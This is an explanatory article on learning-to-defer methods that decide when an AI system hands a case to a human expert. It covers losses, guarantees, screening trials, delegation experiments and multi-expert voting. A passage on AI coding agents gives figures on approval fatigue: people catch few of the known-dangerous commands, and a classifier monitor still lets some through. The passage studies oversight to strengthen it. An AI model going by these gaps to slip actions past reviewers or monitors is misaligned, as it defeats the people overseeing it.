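3. Choose how often the set may miss the right answer, say 10 percent. With 99 patients, take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, keep every category that scores 0.7 or less, which means every category with a probability of at least 0.3.

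If a patient's probabilities are 0.80 for urgent, 0.15 for soon and 0.05 for routine, the prediction set contains only urgent, and the system accepts that category. If they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the set contains both urgent and soon, so the system refers the patient to a clinician.

The set will contain the right category at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is. A poor model produces larger sets and more referrals. The guarantee requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning roughly that they come from the same population and that their order doesn't matter. If the kind of patient changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also needs ground truth for step 1.

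The 90 percent is an average over all patients, so it could be 95 percent for the older four-fifths of them and only 70 percent for the rest. It also doesn't apply separately to the patients whom the system decides alone. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a single category and 300 get two or more. The larger sets are more likely to include the right category, so perhaps only 3 of them miss it. The single answers could then be wrong for 97 of 700 patients, an error rate of nearly 14 percent, without breaking the guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models with two categories, using conformal prediction to give guarantees about the error rate itself.

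The rejector in learning to defer can also be wrong about whether to trust the model or the human. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to this choice, so that the rejector can return "model", "human" or, when it can't tell which to trust, both. An earlier version of the paper tested two responses to this uncertainty, abstaining and looking for a consensus, and reported improvements over the usual method on a standard set of images. The later version reports safer decisions on tasks that include detecting hate speech.

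### The cost of declining varies from case to case

Chow's rule assigns the same loss, c, to every referral, but the actual loss depends on what the clinician decides. If c is 0.1, the rule refers the patient about whom the system is 85 percent sure. If clinicians are right about only 70 percent of such patients, the referral has an expected loss of 0.30, twice the 0.15 expected if the system decides, and it also takes up clinicians' time.

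The rule can also let the system decide for patients it should refer to a clinician. It lets the system decide when its confidence is 93 percent, at an expected loss of 0.07. If a clinician would be right 99 percent of the time and the consultation adds 0.02 to the loss, referring the patient would have an expected loss of only 0.03.

Better calibration would not fix either mistake, because the system's confidence was accurate in both cases. Learning to defer replaces the constant c with an estimate of how well the clinician will do with each patient.

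## How does a system learn whom to trust on each case?

For each case, a system that learns to defer compares the chance that its own answer is right with the chance that the human's would be. The best rule for using these probabilities is simple, but most of the research is about how to train a system to follow it when nobody knows either probability.

### The deferral loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier gives an answer, and a rejector r is 0 if the system uses that answer and 1 if it defers to the human. If the system decides, it loses 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. If it defers, it loses 1 when the human is wrong, plus a fee c for asking. The deferral loss on one case is therefore

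(1 − r) × (model's error) + r × (human's error + c)

where each error is either 1 or 0.

Let p be the probability that the model is right about a case, and h the probability that the human is. The expected loss is 1 − p if the system decides and 1 − h + c if it defers. Deferring is better when 1 − h + c is less than 1 − p, which is the same as

h − c > p

The system should defer when h, the human's chance of being right, exceeds the system's own chance by more than the fee for asking. If the human never makes a mistake, h is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule.

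Suppose the hospital's system has to classify each of two patients as urgent, soon or routine, and a consultation costs 0.02. One patient has a disease that clinicians hardly ever see. The system is 60 percent sure of its answer, and clinicians are right about half the time. The other patient has a worn hip. The system is 85 percent sure, and a clinician who watches the patient walk is right 97 percent of the time.

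| Patient | Expected loss if the system decides | Expected loss if the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Worn hip | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If the system refers the case it is least confident about, the clinician gets the patient with the rare disease, and the total expected loss is 0.67. The loss would be 0.55 if the system referred nobody, and 0.45 if it referred the patient with the worn hip.

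The rule is applied to each case separately, so it doesn't account for limits on the clinicians' workload. With several experts, the system subtracts the fee from each expert's chance of being right and compares its own chance with the highest result.

### Learning the rule from past cases

The simplest approach is to train one model to predict the right category and another to predict whether the clinician will be right, and then compare their estimates. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model learns nothing about the clinician's strengths. Suppose the hospital's model can only add up a weighted score for each patient. Clinicians judge most patients perfectly, but no such score can sort that group, though one could sort the remaining patients perfectly. A model trained on everyone will compromise and may sort neither group well. The model would do better to concentrate on the smaller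 group and leave the rest to the clinicians.

One could instead search for the classifier and rejector that together have the lowest deferral loss on past cases. This is hard because the loss counts mistakes, and neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the number of mistakes stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better.

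A better search algorithm would not solve the problem in general. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear classifiers and rejectors, which compare a weighted sum of a case's features with a threshold. Without deferral, a computer can quickly find a perfect linear classifier if one exists. Once the system can defer, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a classifier and rejector that together do even slightly better than guessing, even if a perfect pair exists. This result holds unless two classes of problem, NP and RP, are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. In the proof, the human always answers "no". The system can then say "yes" only when the rejector keeps the case and the classifier says "yes", so it must learn two boundaries from examples that show only where both conditions hold. Researchers already knew that problem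 was hard. The paper also gives an exact method, but it works only for data sets of moderate size.

### A smooth substitute for the loss

Designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that they can reduce step by step and whose minimum should give the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more category. For each patient, the network gives a score to urgent, soon, routine and defer, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If s(y) is the share of the right category, the loss is

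−log s(y) − a × log s(defer)

where a is 1 if the clinician was right about this patient and 0 if not.

The term −log s(y) is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the right category has the whole share and grows as that share shrinks. The other term applies the same loss to "defer", but only for patients whom the clinician got right. For those patients, training pushes up the shares of both the right category and "defer", though a larger share for one leaves less for the other. When the clinician was wrong, only the usual loss remains, and raising the right category's share takes share away from "defer".

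Over many similar patients, the two terms balance when each category's share is its probability divided by 1 + h and the share of "defer" is h/(1 + h). Dividing by the same number keeps the order, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when h is greater than p. For the worn hip, the likeliest category gets 0.85/1.97, or 0.43, and "defer" gets 0.97/1.97, or 0.49, so the system defers. For the rare disease, the shares are 0.40 and 0.33, so the system decides. To include a fee, later versions of the loss replace the variable a with 1 minus the whole cost of deferring.

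Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five of the categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent when they trained separate networks to predict the category and the expert's reliability.

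They also simulated 200 data sets with two groups, like the hospital's majority and minority. With the original loss, their method did no better than separate training. When they changed the loss so that the classifier ignored every case the expert got right, the method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. However, the altered loss no longer guarantees the best rule, even with unlimited data.

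Reducing mistakes overall can also increase them for one group. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets and a simulated moderator. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the moderator, but 45 for a system that used the decision of whichever was more confident. The exact method in *Who Should Predict?* can require equal error rates across groups, though this may reduce accuracy.

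### Estimating how reliable the human is

The softmax surrogate can make good decisions while giving impossible estimates of the human's reliability. The share of "defer" should be h/(1 + h), where h is the chance that the human is right, so h equals the share divided by 1 minus the share. A share of 0.6 gives an h of 1.5, a 150 percent chance that the clinician is right. The share should never exceed one half, but nothing in the network prevents it. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, got estimates above 100 percent for 39.4 percent of their test images.

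Their alternative, the one-versus-all loss, replaces the competition for shares with separate yes-or-no questions. The network estimates whether each category ("urgent", "soon" and "routine") is right for the patient, and whether the clinician will be right. If the right category is "urgent", training raises the "urgent" score and lowers the scores for "soon" and "routine". It raises the clinician's score if the clinician was right and lowers it otherwise. Each score converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

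When Verma and Nalisnick capped the softmax estimates at 100 percent, the estimates differed from the expert's actual reliability by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points for the one-versus-all loss. The one-versus-all loss was also about as accurate as softmax or better in tests on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, but its category probabilities need not add up to 1. If the fee changes after training, a sound estimate of h lets the hospital subtract the new fee and compare again.

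### What the guarantees cover

Both surrogates are Bayes-consistent, meaning that minimising them gives the optimal rule if the data are unlimited and the system can represent any function. Real systems choose from a limited set of functions, and minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over that set can select a bad one when a good one is available. Realizable consistency rules this out when some classifier and rejector in the set make no mistakes together, by guaranteeing that minimising the surrogate over the set finds such a pair. It gives no guarantee when some mistakes are unavoidable, as in most of medicine, so neither property implies the other.

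Mozannar and colleagues showed that the softmax and one-versus-all surrogates lack realizable consistency. They built a test in which a perfect linear pair existed, and every earlier method failed to find a good one. Part of the reason is visible in the softmax loss. When the clinician is right, the loss rewards a high share for the right category and for "defer", but the two can't both be 1. Even a perfect system has a positive loss on such patients, and training may accept real mistakes elsewhere to reduce it. Mozannar and colleagues proposed this loss instead:

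−2 log (s(y) + a × s(defer))

It falls to zero if the right category and "defer" have the whole share between them, however they divide it.

They could not tell whether this loss was also Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is. For the set of functions actually in use, they also bounded how far the deferral loss can be from its best value when the surrogate loss is a given distance from its own. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantees to several experts and to rejectors trained after the model. The hardness result still applies, so training may fail to reach the surrogate's minimum even when that minimum is the right one.

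Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, compare five surrogate losses and find that each can train badly with many experts, even if it is consistent. In the softmax loss, for example, every expert who is right adds another term, so a case that six of eight experts get right has seven times its normal weight. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training neglects the hard ones, where the choice of who decides matters most.

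Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax for the categories and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. On CIFAR-10 with 8 to 32 simulated experts, their method was about 92 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for a classifier that never deferred. One rival method fell from 86 to 78 percent as the number of experts grew. With human annotators, the new method's combined system was the most accurate throughout. The same rival's classifier alone fell from 89 percent accuracy with 5 annotators to 47 percent with 20.

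The new method learns p and h separately, apart from any shared network layers, and then compares them, much like the simple approach that Mozannar and Sontag criticised. The two results are compatible, because Mozannar and Sontag expected adapting to the human to help most when data or model capacity is limited, and a large network may have enough capacity to fit all the cases.

### Adding a rejector to a finished model

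In joint training, designers train the classifier and the rejector together. In two-stage training, they train the classifier first, freeze it, and then train the rejector. They can also train a rejector for a model that someone else built. This is often the only option with a large language model, because retraining it costs too much or its owner doesn't allow it. Researchers usually call this approach post-hoc deferral.

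*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that the optimal rule for a fixed model is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee. This is the same comparison as before, except that p is now the chance that this particular model is right, even if the model is poor.

A hospital could run its language model on past patients and train a small second model to predict, from a patient's record, the difference in reliability between the language model and the clinician. Suppose that among 100 similar patients, both are right on 75, only the clinician on 15, only the language model on 5, and neither on 5. The clinician is right 10 percentage points more often, so the hospital should refer such patients if the fee is below 0.10. Only the 20 patients on whom exactly one was right show who is better, so the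 hospital may need many records to estimate a small difference.

A threshold on the model's confidence is simpler, but it can refer the wrong patient, as with the rare disease. According to Soen and colleagues, earlier work found that such thresholds can fail when the experts are specialised or the cases change. Their method gives each past case two weights, one that is higher if the model handles the case well and one that is higher if the expert does. It then defers cases whose expert weight is much higher than their model weight. The hospital can change how many patients it refers by adjusting one threshold, without retraining. In their tests the method was competitive with common alternatives and held up better when they corrupted the data.

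Two-stage training also has practical advantages, according to Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. A jointly trained classifier may learn almost nothing about the cases it is likely to hand over, in which case it can't advise clinicians on those patients or take over when the clinicians are away. However, a frozen model loses the benefit of training a classifier to make up for the human's weaknesses, a benefit that Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. For a hospital whose clinicians also want a second opinion, a frozen general model and a separate rejector seem the safer choice.

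### Adopting an answer or using it as evidence

All these methods adopt the human's answer unchanged once the system has deferred. But in a value-of-information calculation the answer is only evidence, so the system could still leave the patient in place after the 75 percent clinician said "move up."

Which expert a system should ask depends on whether it must adopt the answer as given or can correct it first. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who follows daily changes well but always predicts too high a temperature. Suppose the forecasts are always 3 degrees too high and the loss is the square of the error. Adopting a forecast then gives a loss of 9, so a system whose own forecasts have an average loss of 4 should never ask if it must adopt the answer. If it knows about the bias and can subtract 3 degrees, the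 loss falls to zero, and asking is worthwhile at any fee below 4.

The system has to learn the correction while it decides whether to buy more answers. In the method that Montreuil and colleagues propose, each round goes as follows:

1. The system makes its own prediction and sees which experts are available and what they charge.
2. For each expert, it fixes a correction that depends on how far the expert's answer turns out to be from its own prediction. It learns the correction from answers it bought earlier, combining what it knows about that expert with what it knows about all of them.
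3. It estimates how much each corrected answer would reduce its error. It adds a bonus for experts it is still uncertain about and subtracts the fee.
4. If the best result is above zero, it buys that expert's answer and applies the correction. Otherwise it uses its own prediction.
5. It learns the true outcome and updates its estimates.

Without the bonus, the system could give up on a useful expert before learning how to correct the expert's answers. Early mistakes may come from a poor correction and be only weak evidence of the expert's ability.

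Montreuil and colleagues prove that the method's average extra loss over an ideal system that already knew the best corrections shrinks towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the best corrections and the expected errors follow fixed, fairly simple formulas, that the true outcome appears after every round, and that asking doesn't affect the outcome.

They tested the method on one synthetic stream of data and three of real weather measurements. Its total cost, including fees, was 2 to 7 percent lower than that of the best of seven methods that adopt answers unchanged. They also tried six prices on one weather stream. The method had the lowest cost at every price, and it bought answers in 96 percent of rounds at the lowest price and 0.1 percent at the highest.

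Most of the gain probably came from correcting the answers. At the standard fees, the system bought an answer in every scored round on two of the four streams, so it saved nothing there by choosing when to ask. When rival methods used the same corrections, one matched the system on three of the streams.

The experts in these tests were other models or simulated sensors. But a clinician who learns that the system lowers every estimate might start giving higher ones, which would make the old correction wrong. Correction also changes the clinician's role from making the decision to advising the system.

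### What the training data must contain

Training a rejector takes more than the records that most organisations keep. Leitão and colleagues use the example of fraud detection, where a model checks thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5 percent of them. Applied to the hospital, the main requirements are these:

- The standard methods need the clinician's answer for every patient in the training data, including easy ones that no clinician would normally see.
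- They need a right answer from another source. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest a consensus of three or more radiologists as the right answer and the opinion of a different radiologist as the human's. Nobody can supply an equivalent for the citizens' panel's priority rule.
- The patients whom clinicians reviewed must resemble the others. They won't if an earlier system referred only the patients it was unsure about.
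- The outcome must be visible whatever the decision was. If a patient moves to the top of the list and has the operation, the hospital never learns whether he could safely have waited.
- The clinicians and the patients must stay much the same after training.

Researchers have worked most on the problem of missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on the cases with human answers to predict when the human would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. They had human answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. The resulting system was 96.3 percent accurate, compared with 95.2 percent for the simulated annotator alone and 95.1 percent for a system that trained separate models and compared their confidence. However, they chose the 5,000 images at random, and Leitão and colleagues point out that the method fails when the reviewed cases differ from the others.

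Other methods are designed to need fewer human answers. Charusaie and colleagues let the system choose which cases to ask the human about during training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a single model for many experts. The model infers what kinds of mistakes an expert makes from a few of that expert's past answers, paired with the correct ones. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that learns from cases as they arrive, without a fixed training set, while the available experts change.

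If the cases that clinicians review are unrepresentative, the hospital can also send them a random sample of the others. For example, if it refers one in twenty of the patients the system would normally handle alone, each patient in this sample counts as twenty in the training data. This weighting makes the estimates right on average but noisy, and it can't make up for a kind of patient that clinicians never review.

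In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) reduce this kind of noise in a related problem, where the system also chooses what extra information to acquire for the expert and the training records show the effect of only some of it. They use a reference expert whose mistakes are known on every record. In the hospital, the model itself could be the reference, since it can answer for every past patient. Suppose the random sample shows that clinicians are wrong about 10 percent of the patients the model gets right and 60 percent of those it gets wrong. If the model is wrong about 20 percent of all similar patients, the clinicians' overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20 percent. The small sample is then needed only to estimate the 10 and 60 percent figures, because the model's error rate comes from the full set of records.

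## Do people and AI systems decide better when cases are divided this way?

When researchers replay past decisions, dividing cases between clinicians and an AI system often gives better results than leaving them all to either one. This gain may not hold in practice, because people may decide differently once a system chooses which cases they see. In one experiment, people's accuracy on deferred cases depended on what information the system gave them. Data from AI agents suggest that people approve nearly everything they are asked about, including harmful commands.

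### Three ways to test a deferral system

The easiest test to run uses a simulated expert, such as the one Mozannar and Sontag programmed to classify five of ten categories perfectly. This can show that a training method finds an expert's strengths if there are any, but not that real experts have strengths the system lacks.

In a replay, researchers take old cases with a clinician's recorded answer and a known outcome. They let the system choose which cases to decide itself and use the clinician's answer for the rest. The result therefore reflects real mistakes, including any that clinicians and the system share. But the clinicians gave those answers during their normal work, with no AI system selecting their cases, and a replay assumes they would have answered the same way if one had.

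A live test doesn't need that assumption. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, though the participants are often volunteers doing an unfamiliar task for half an hour. A randomised trial in a working clinic measures what happens to patients, but if it changes several things at once, researchers can't tell which one mattered.

### Breast screening on past records

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) independently. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used records of 1.2 million examinations to build and test a system that takes over part of one radiologist's reading. It clears an examination if its suspicion score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and leaves everything in between to the radiologist. These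 are the results at two screening sites whose data the system had not seen in training:

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI, with uncertain cases left to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the two together did better than the radiologist alone on both, because the AI decided only the examinations for which its confidence was highest. It correctly cleared 63 percent of all examinations without a radiologist.

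The replay assumes that radiologists accept every confident prediction, but in the product that Leibig and colleagues describe, radiologists would see a prefilled normal report or a warning and could overrule either. The test also included only cancers that the programme had found, so it can't show what happens with cancers that both radiologists missed. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

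*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which adds a rejector to a finished diagnostic model. For each confidence score the model can give, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right, and it defers where the clinicians do better. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because cancers are rare, and in one of its American data sets it had only 26 to learn from. On the records of 25,856 British women, CoDoC had 25 percent fewer false positives than the standard double reading and found as many cancers. Readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

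Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using data from Bangladesh. Deferral reduced false positives for three of them. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and even a deferral rule fitted to the test data itself barely improved on those systems. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before it sets up a rejector. If the best rule in hindsight hardly beats the system alone, deferral is not worth the clinicians' time.

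### What the Swedish trial changed

The strongest evidence from live use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. These percentages are lower than the German ones partly because they count cancers that appeared after a normal screening, called interval cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed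 that the AI group did not do appreciably worse, which was the trial's main question, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

MASAI did not test learning to defer. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case alone, though it influenced how many people looked at it. The AI also sorted cases by cancer risk, without estimating whether a radiologist would do better than the software. The results support giving risky scans more attention, but they don't show that a system could safely clear 63 percent of scans by itself. The marks on the images may also explain more of the extra cancers detected than the sorting does, since the AI group received both. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as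 the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography that had reported results.

### What to tell the person who gets the case

A system that defers a case to a person could also show its own best guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether it should. They recruited 198 people online and asked each of them whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. This can be hard to tell when the animal is a speck on the horizon.

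An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, though the participants did not know this. Each photograph came with one of four messages:

- no information about the AI
- a note that the AI had deferred
- the AI's prediction
- both the note and the prediction

People were right 58.4 percent of the time with no information and 61.9 percent when told only that the AI had deferred. Showing them the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent, averaged over the conditions in which they were and were not told about the deferral.

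Bondi and colleagues selected the photographs so that the AI was right about half of them. Compared with no information, a correct prediction shown on its own raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. This is probably because people already agreed with the AI on most of the photographs it got right but on far fewer of those it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more answers. People also followed the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer.

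Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. Two experts who knew the photographs also did better with the note. The researchers still doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks. The effects are also small, and even in the best condition, people were not far above the 50 percent they would get by guessing. In the project's older records, individual volunteers were right about 96 percent of the time on a broader set of photographs, so a system that relied on that average would greatly overestimate people's accuracy on the cases it defers.

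A hospital might similarly have to choose whether to show the citizens' panel the provisional priority rule before members discuss their own. The experiment gives some reason to wait, but its participants worked alone on questions with right answers.

### Who should choose the cases

In the studies so far, the system chose which cases to hand over. People could also make that choice themselves, as when a clinician takes the difficult patients and leaves the rest to the software. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared the two arrangements. Online workers sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories for each. They earned money for every right answer, including those the AI gave on their behalf.

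| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which can pass photographs to people | 87.0% |

The AI handed a photograph to a person when its confidence was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is Chow's rule with a fixed estimate of human error. Only 3 of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the combined accuracy below what the AI achieved alone.

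Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87 percent figure afterwards, so it warrants some caution. The people in that group classified all 100 photographs as if working alone, and the researchers then used their answers only where the AI was unsure. The 74 percent figure, by contrast, comes from people who actually chose what to delegate.

A further experiment found that people delegated badly because they were poor judges of which photographs were hard. Distrust of the AI does not seem to be the reason, since they mostly handed the AI the photographs they felt unsure about. But on photographs that fewer than 70 percent of people could classify, their confidence had almost no relation to difficulty. The AI's confidence was a better guide, averaging 76.9 percent against an accuracy of 77 percent. Many language models are overconfident and would not have this advantage.

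Fügener and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They advised people to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain. People delegated 34 percent of photographs instead of 13 percent, but accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 76.7 percent, which could be chance.
- They enforced the same rule automatically. Accuracy reached 77.5 percent, about the same as the AI alone.
- In a later experiment, they showed people the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. Neither accuracy nor the rate of delegation changed noticeably.

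People seem able to follow a good rule for delegating, but the rule depends on an estimate of their own ability that they don't have. The hospital's system should probably choose the cases, as long as it is well calibrated.

### Agents that stop to ask

AI agents that write and run software now ask people questions on a large scale. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including its programming agent Claude Code, and The Greek Courier reprinted the study as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35 percent of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 percent to get diagnostic information, and 13 percent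 to ask about a vague request. The value of these questions depends on how often an answer changed what the agent did, which the figures don't show.

Claude Code asked for permission before running commands or changing files, whether or not it was uncertain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

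That could be reasonable if 97 percent of the commands were harmless. However, the software vendor Hyrax relays figures from a test of commands known to be dangerous, in which testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

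Users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39 percent of them. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. Plans may also just need changing more often, but users can judge a plan against what they want, much as they can with LookOut's question about a meeting.

Companies have responded by asking people less. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action, and when it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7 percent of chats. Willison, who writes about software, agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. These figures also come from companies reporting on their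 own products, and a classifier can catch more dangerous commands just by blocking more of everything.

### Why gains on paper shrink

Suppose the hospital's system would refer 300 patients to clinicians. According to past records, the system would be wrong about 60 of them and the clinicians about 30, so referring them should avoid 30 errors. But suppose the clinicians can now see the system's suggestion, and approve it without checking for half of the patients. They repeat the system's 30 errors on those 150 patients and make 15 of their own on the other 150. That is 45 errors in total, so the referrals now avoid only 15.

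When clinicians approve suggestions unread, referring patients to them can stop being worthwhile. Suppose a consultation costs 0.06 per patient. In the old records, clinicians are right 90 percent of the time and the system 80 percent, so the gain of 0.10 justifies the consultation. If clinicians approve half the suggestions unread, they are right only 85 percent of the time. The gain falls to 0.05, which is less than the cost, so the system should decide these patients' cases alone. The hospital could not learn this from the old records, so it would have to measure clinicians' accuracy again on the cases it actually refers.

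Clinicians who rarely see routine patients might also lose practice or forget what an ordinary case looks like. None of these studies could detect that, because Bondi and colleagues' task took 20 to 30 minutes, Fügener and colleagues' took about an hour, and the MASAI radiologists still read every scan. Better AI systems may make the problem worse. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* argues that as a system improves, people find its failures harder to recognise because the remaining mistakes look more convincing.

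The hospital could hide the system's suggestion until the clinician has given an opinion. Leibig and colleagues designed their product partly this way. It shows no prediction for the examinations it refers, and it warns of a likely cancer only after the radiologist has rated the scan unsuspicious. The Serengeti experiment supports withholding the prediction, but the replay could not test how radiologists would respond to the warnings.

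The hospital could also mix in some old cases with known outcomes to check whether clinicians are still paying attention, much as the testers of Claude Code received commands known to be dangerous. If clinicians start to miss these cases, the hospital can send them fewer cases or stop showing them suggestions. It can't check a citizens' panel this way, because the panel's question has no ground truth.

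## What if the experts disagree?

Experts may disagree because at least one of them has made a mistake, or because they want different things. If two clinicians disagree about whether a patient will get worse within a month, the patient's condition over that month will show who was right. But if members of the citizens' panel disagree about how much pain should outweigh a year of waiting, they may all have the facts right. Researchers who study learning to defer have developed good methods for handling mistakes, but these methods can mislead when the disagreement is about values.

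### Choosing one expert

With several experts, the system subtracts each one's fee from their chance of being right, and defers to the expert with the highest result if it beats the system's own chance. Suppose the system is 70 percent sure about a patient with a heart condition:

| Who decides | Chance of being right | Fee | Chance minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| General practitioner | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
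| Cardiologist | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Senior surgeon | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The cardiologist should decide, even though the surgeon is slightly more reliable. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) uses a more general cost that can also give one expert's mistakes more weight than another's. The rule would send every such patient to the cardiologist, however busy she was.

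Training can go wrong if several experts are right about the same case and the method credits only the one it already rates highest. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. One expert's small early lead can then grow until the system stops deferring to a specialist in rare conditions.

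### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. Suppose 11 clinicians vote on whether a patient will get worse, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

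where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 11. The sum is about 0.75. With 101 clinicians it would be about 0.98. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, though, a majority of 11 would be right just 25 percent of the time.

A majority vote helps much less when the clinicians' errors are not independent. Suppose they all read the same records, which are clear for 60 percent of patients and misleading for the other 40 percent. Each clinician is right about 80 percent of the clear cases and 30 percent of the misleading ones, which is still 60 percent overall. A majority of 11 is then right about 99 percent of the clear cases but only 8 percent of the misleading ones, or 62 percent overall. A very large group would get every clear case right and every misleading one wrong, so it would be right 60 percent of the time, the same as one clinician.

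Data in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) show a similar loss. In the study, 170 paid online workers judged whether tweets were offensive, with about ten workers for each tweet. The workers were right 77 percent of the time on average, and the majority was right 87 percent of the time. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 97 percent of the time. "Right" here means matching the labels in an older dataset, which came from a majority of earlier annotators, so some of the apparent mistakes may be differences of opinion about what is offensive.

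### Asking a committee

Keswani and colleagues built a system that can defer to several people at once. For each case, it gives every expert a weight, including its own classifier, and takes a weighted vote. Training raises the weights of experts who were right about similar cases. To save money, the system can draw a small committee at random, with higher-weighted experts more likely to be chosen. It also ignores some experts at random during training so that it doesn't rely on the best one for everything.

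Keswani and colleagues tested the system with 20 simulated moderators, 15 of them less accurate on tweets in African-American English and 5 less accurate on other tweets. The classifier alone was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for committees of five moderators chosen at random. With learned weights, the system was right 92 percent of the time. When they trained it to reduce the error rate for whichever dialect group fared worse, its accuracy rose to 98 percent, even with committees of five.

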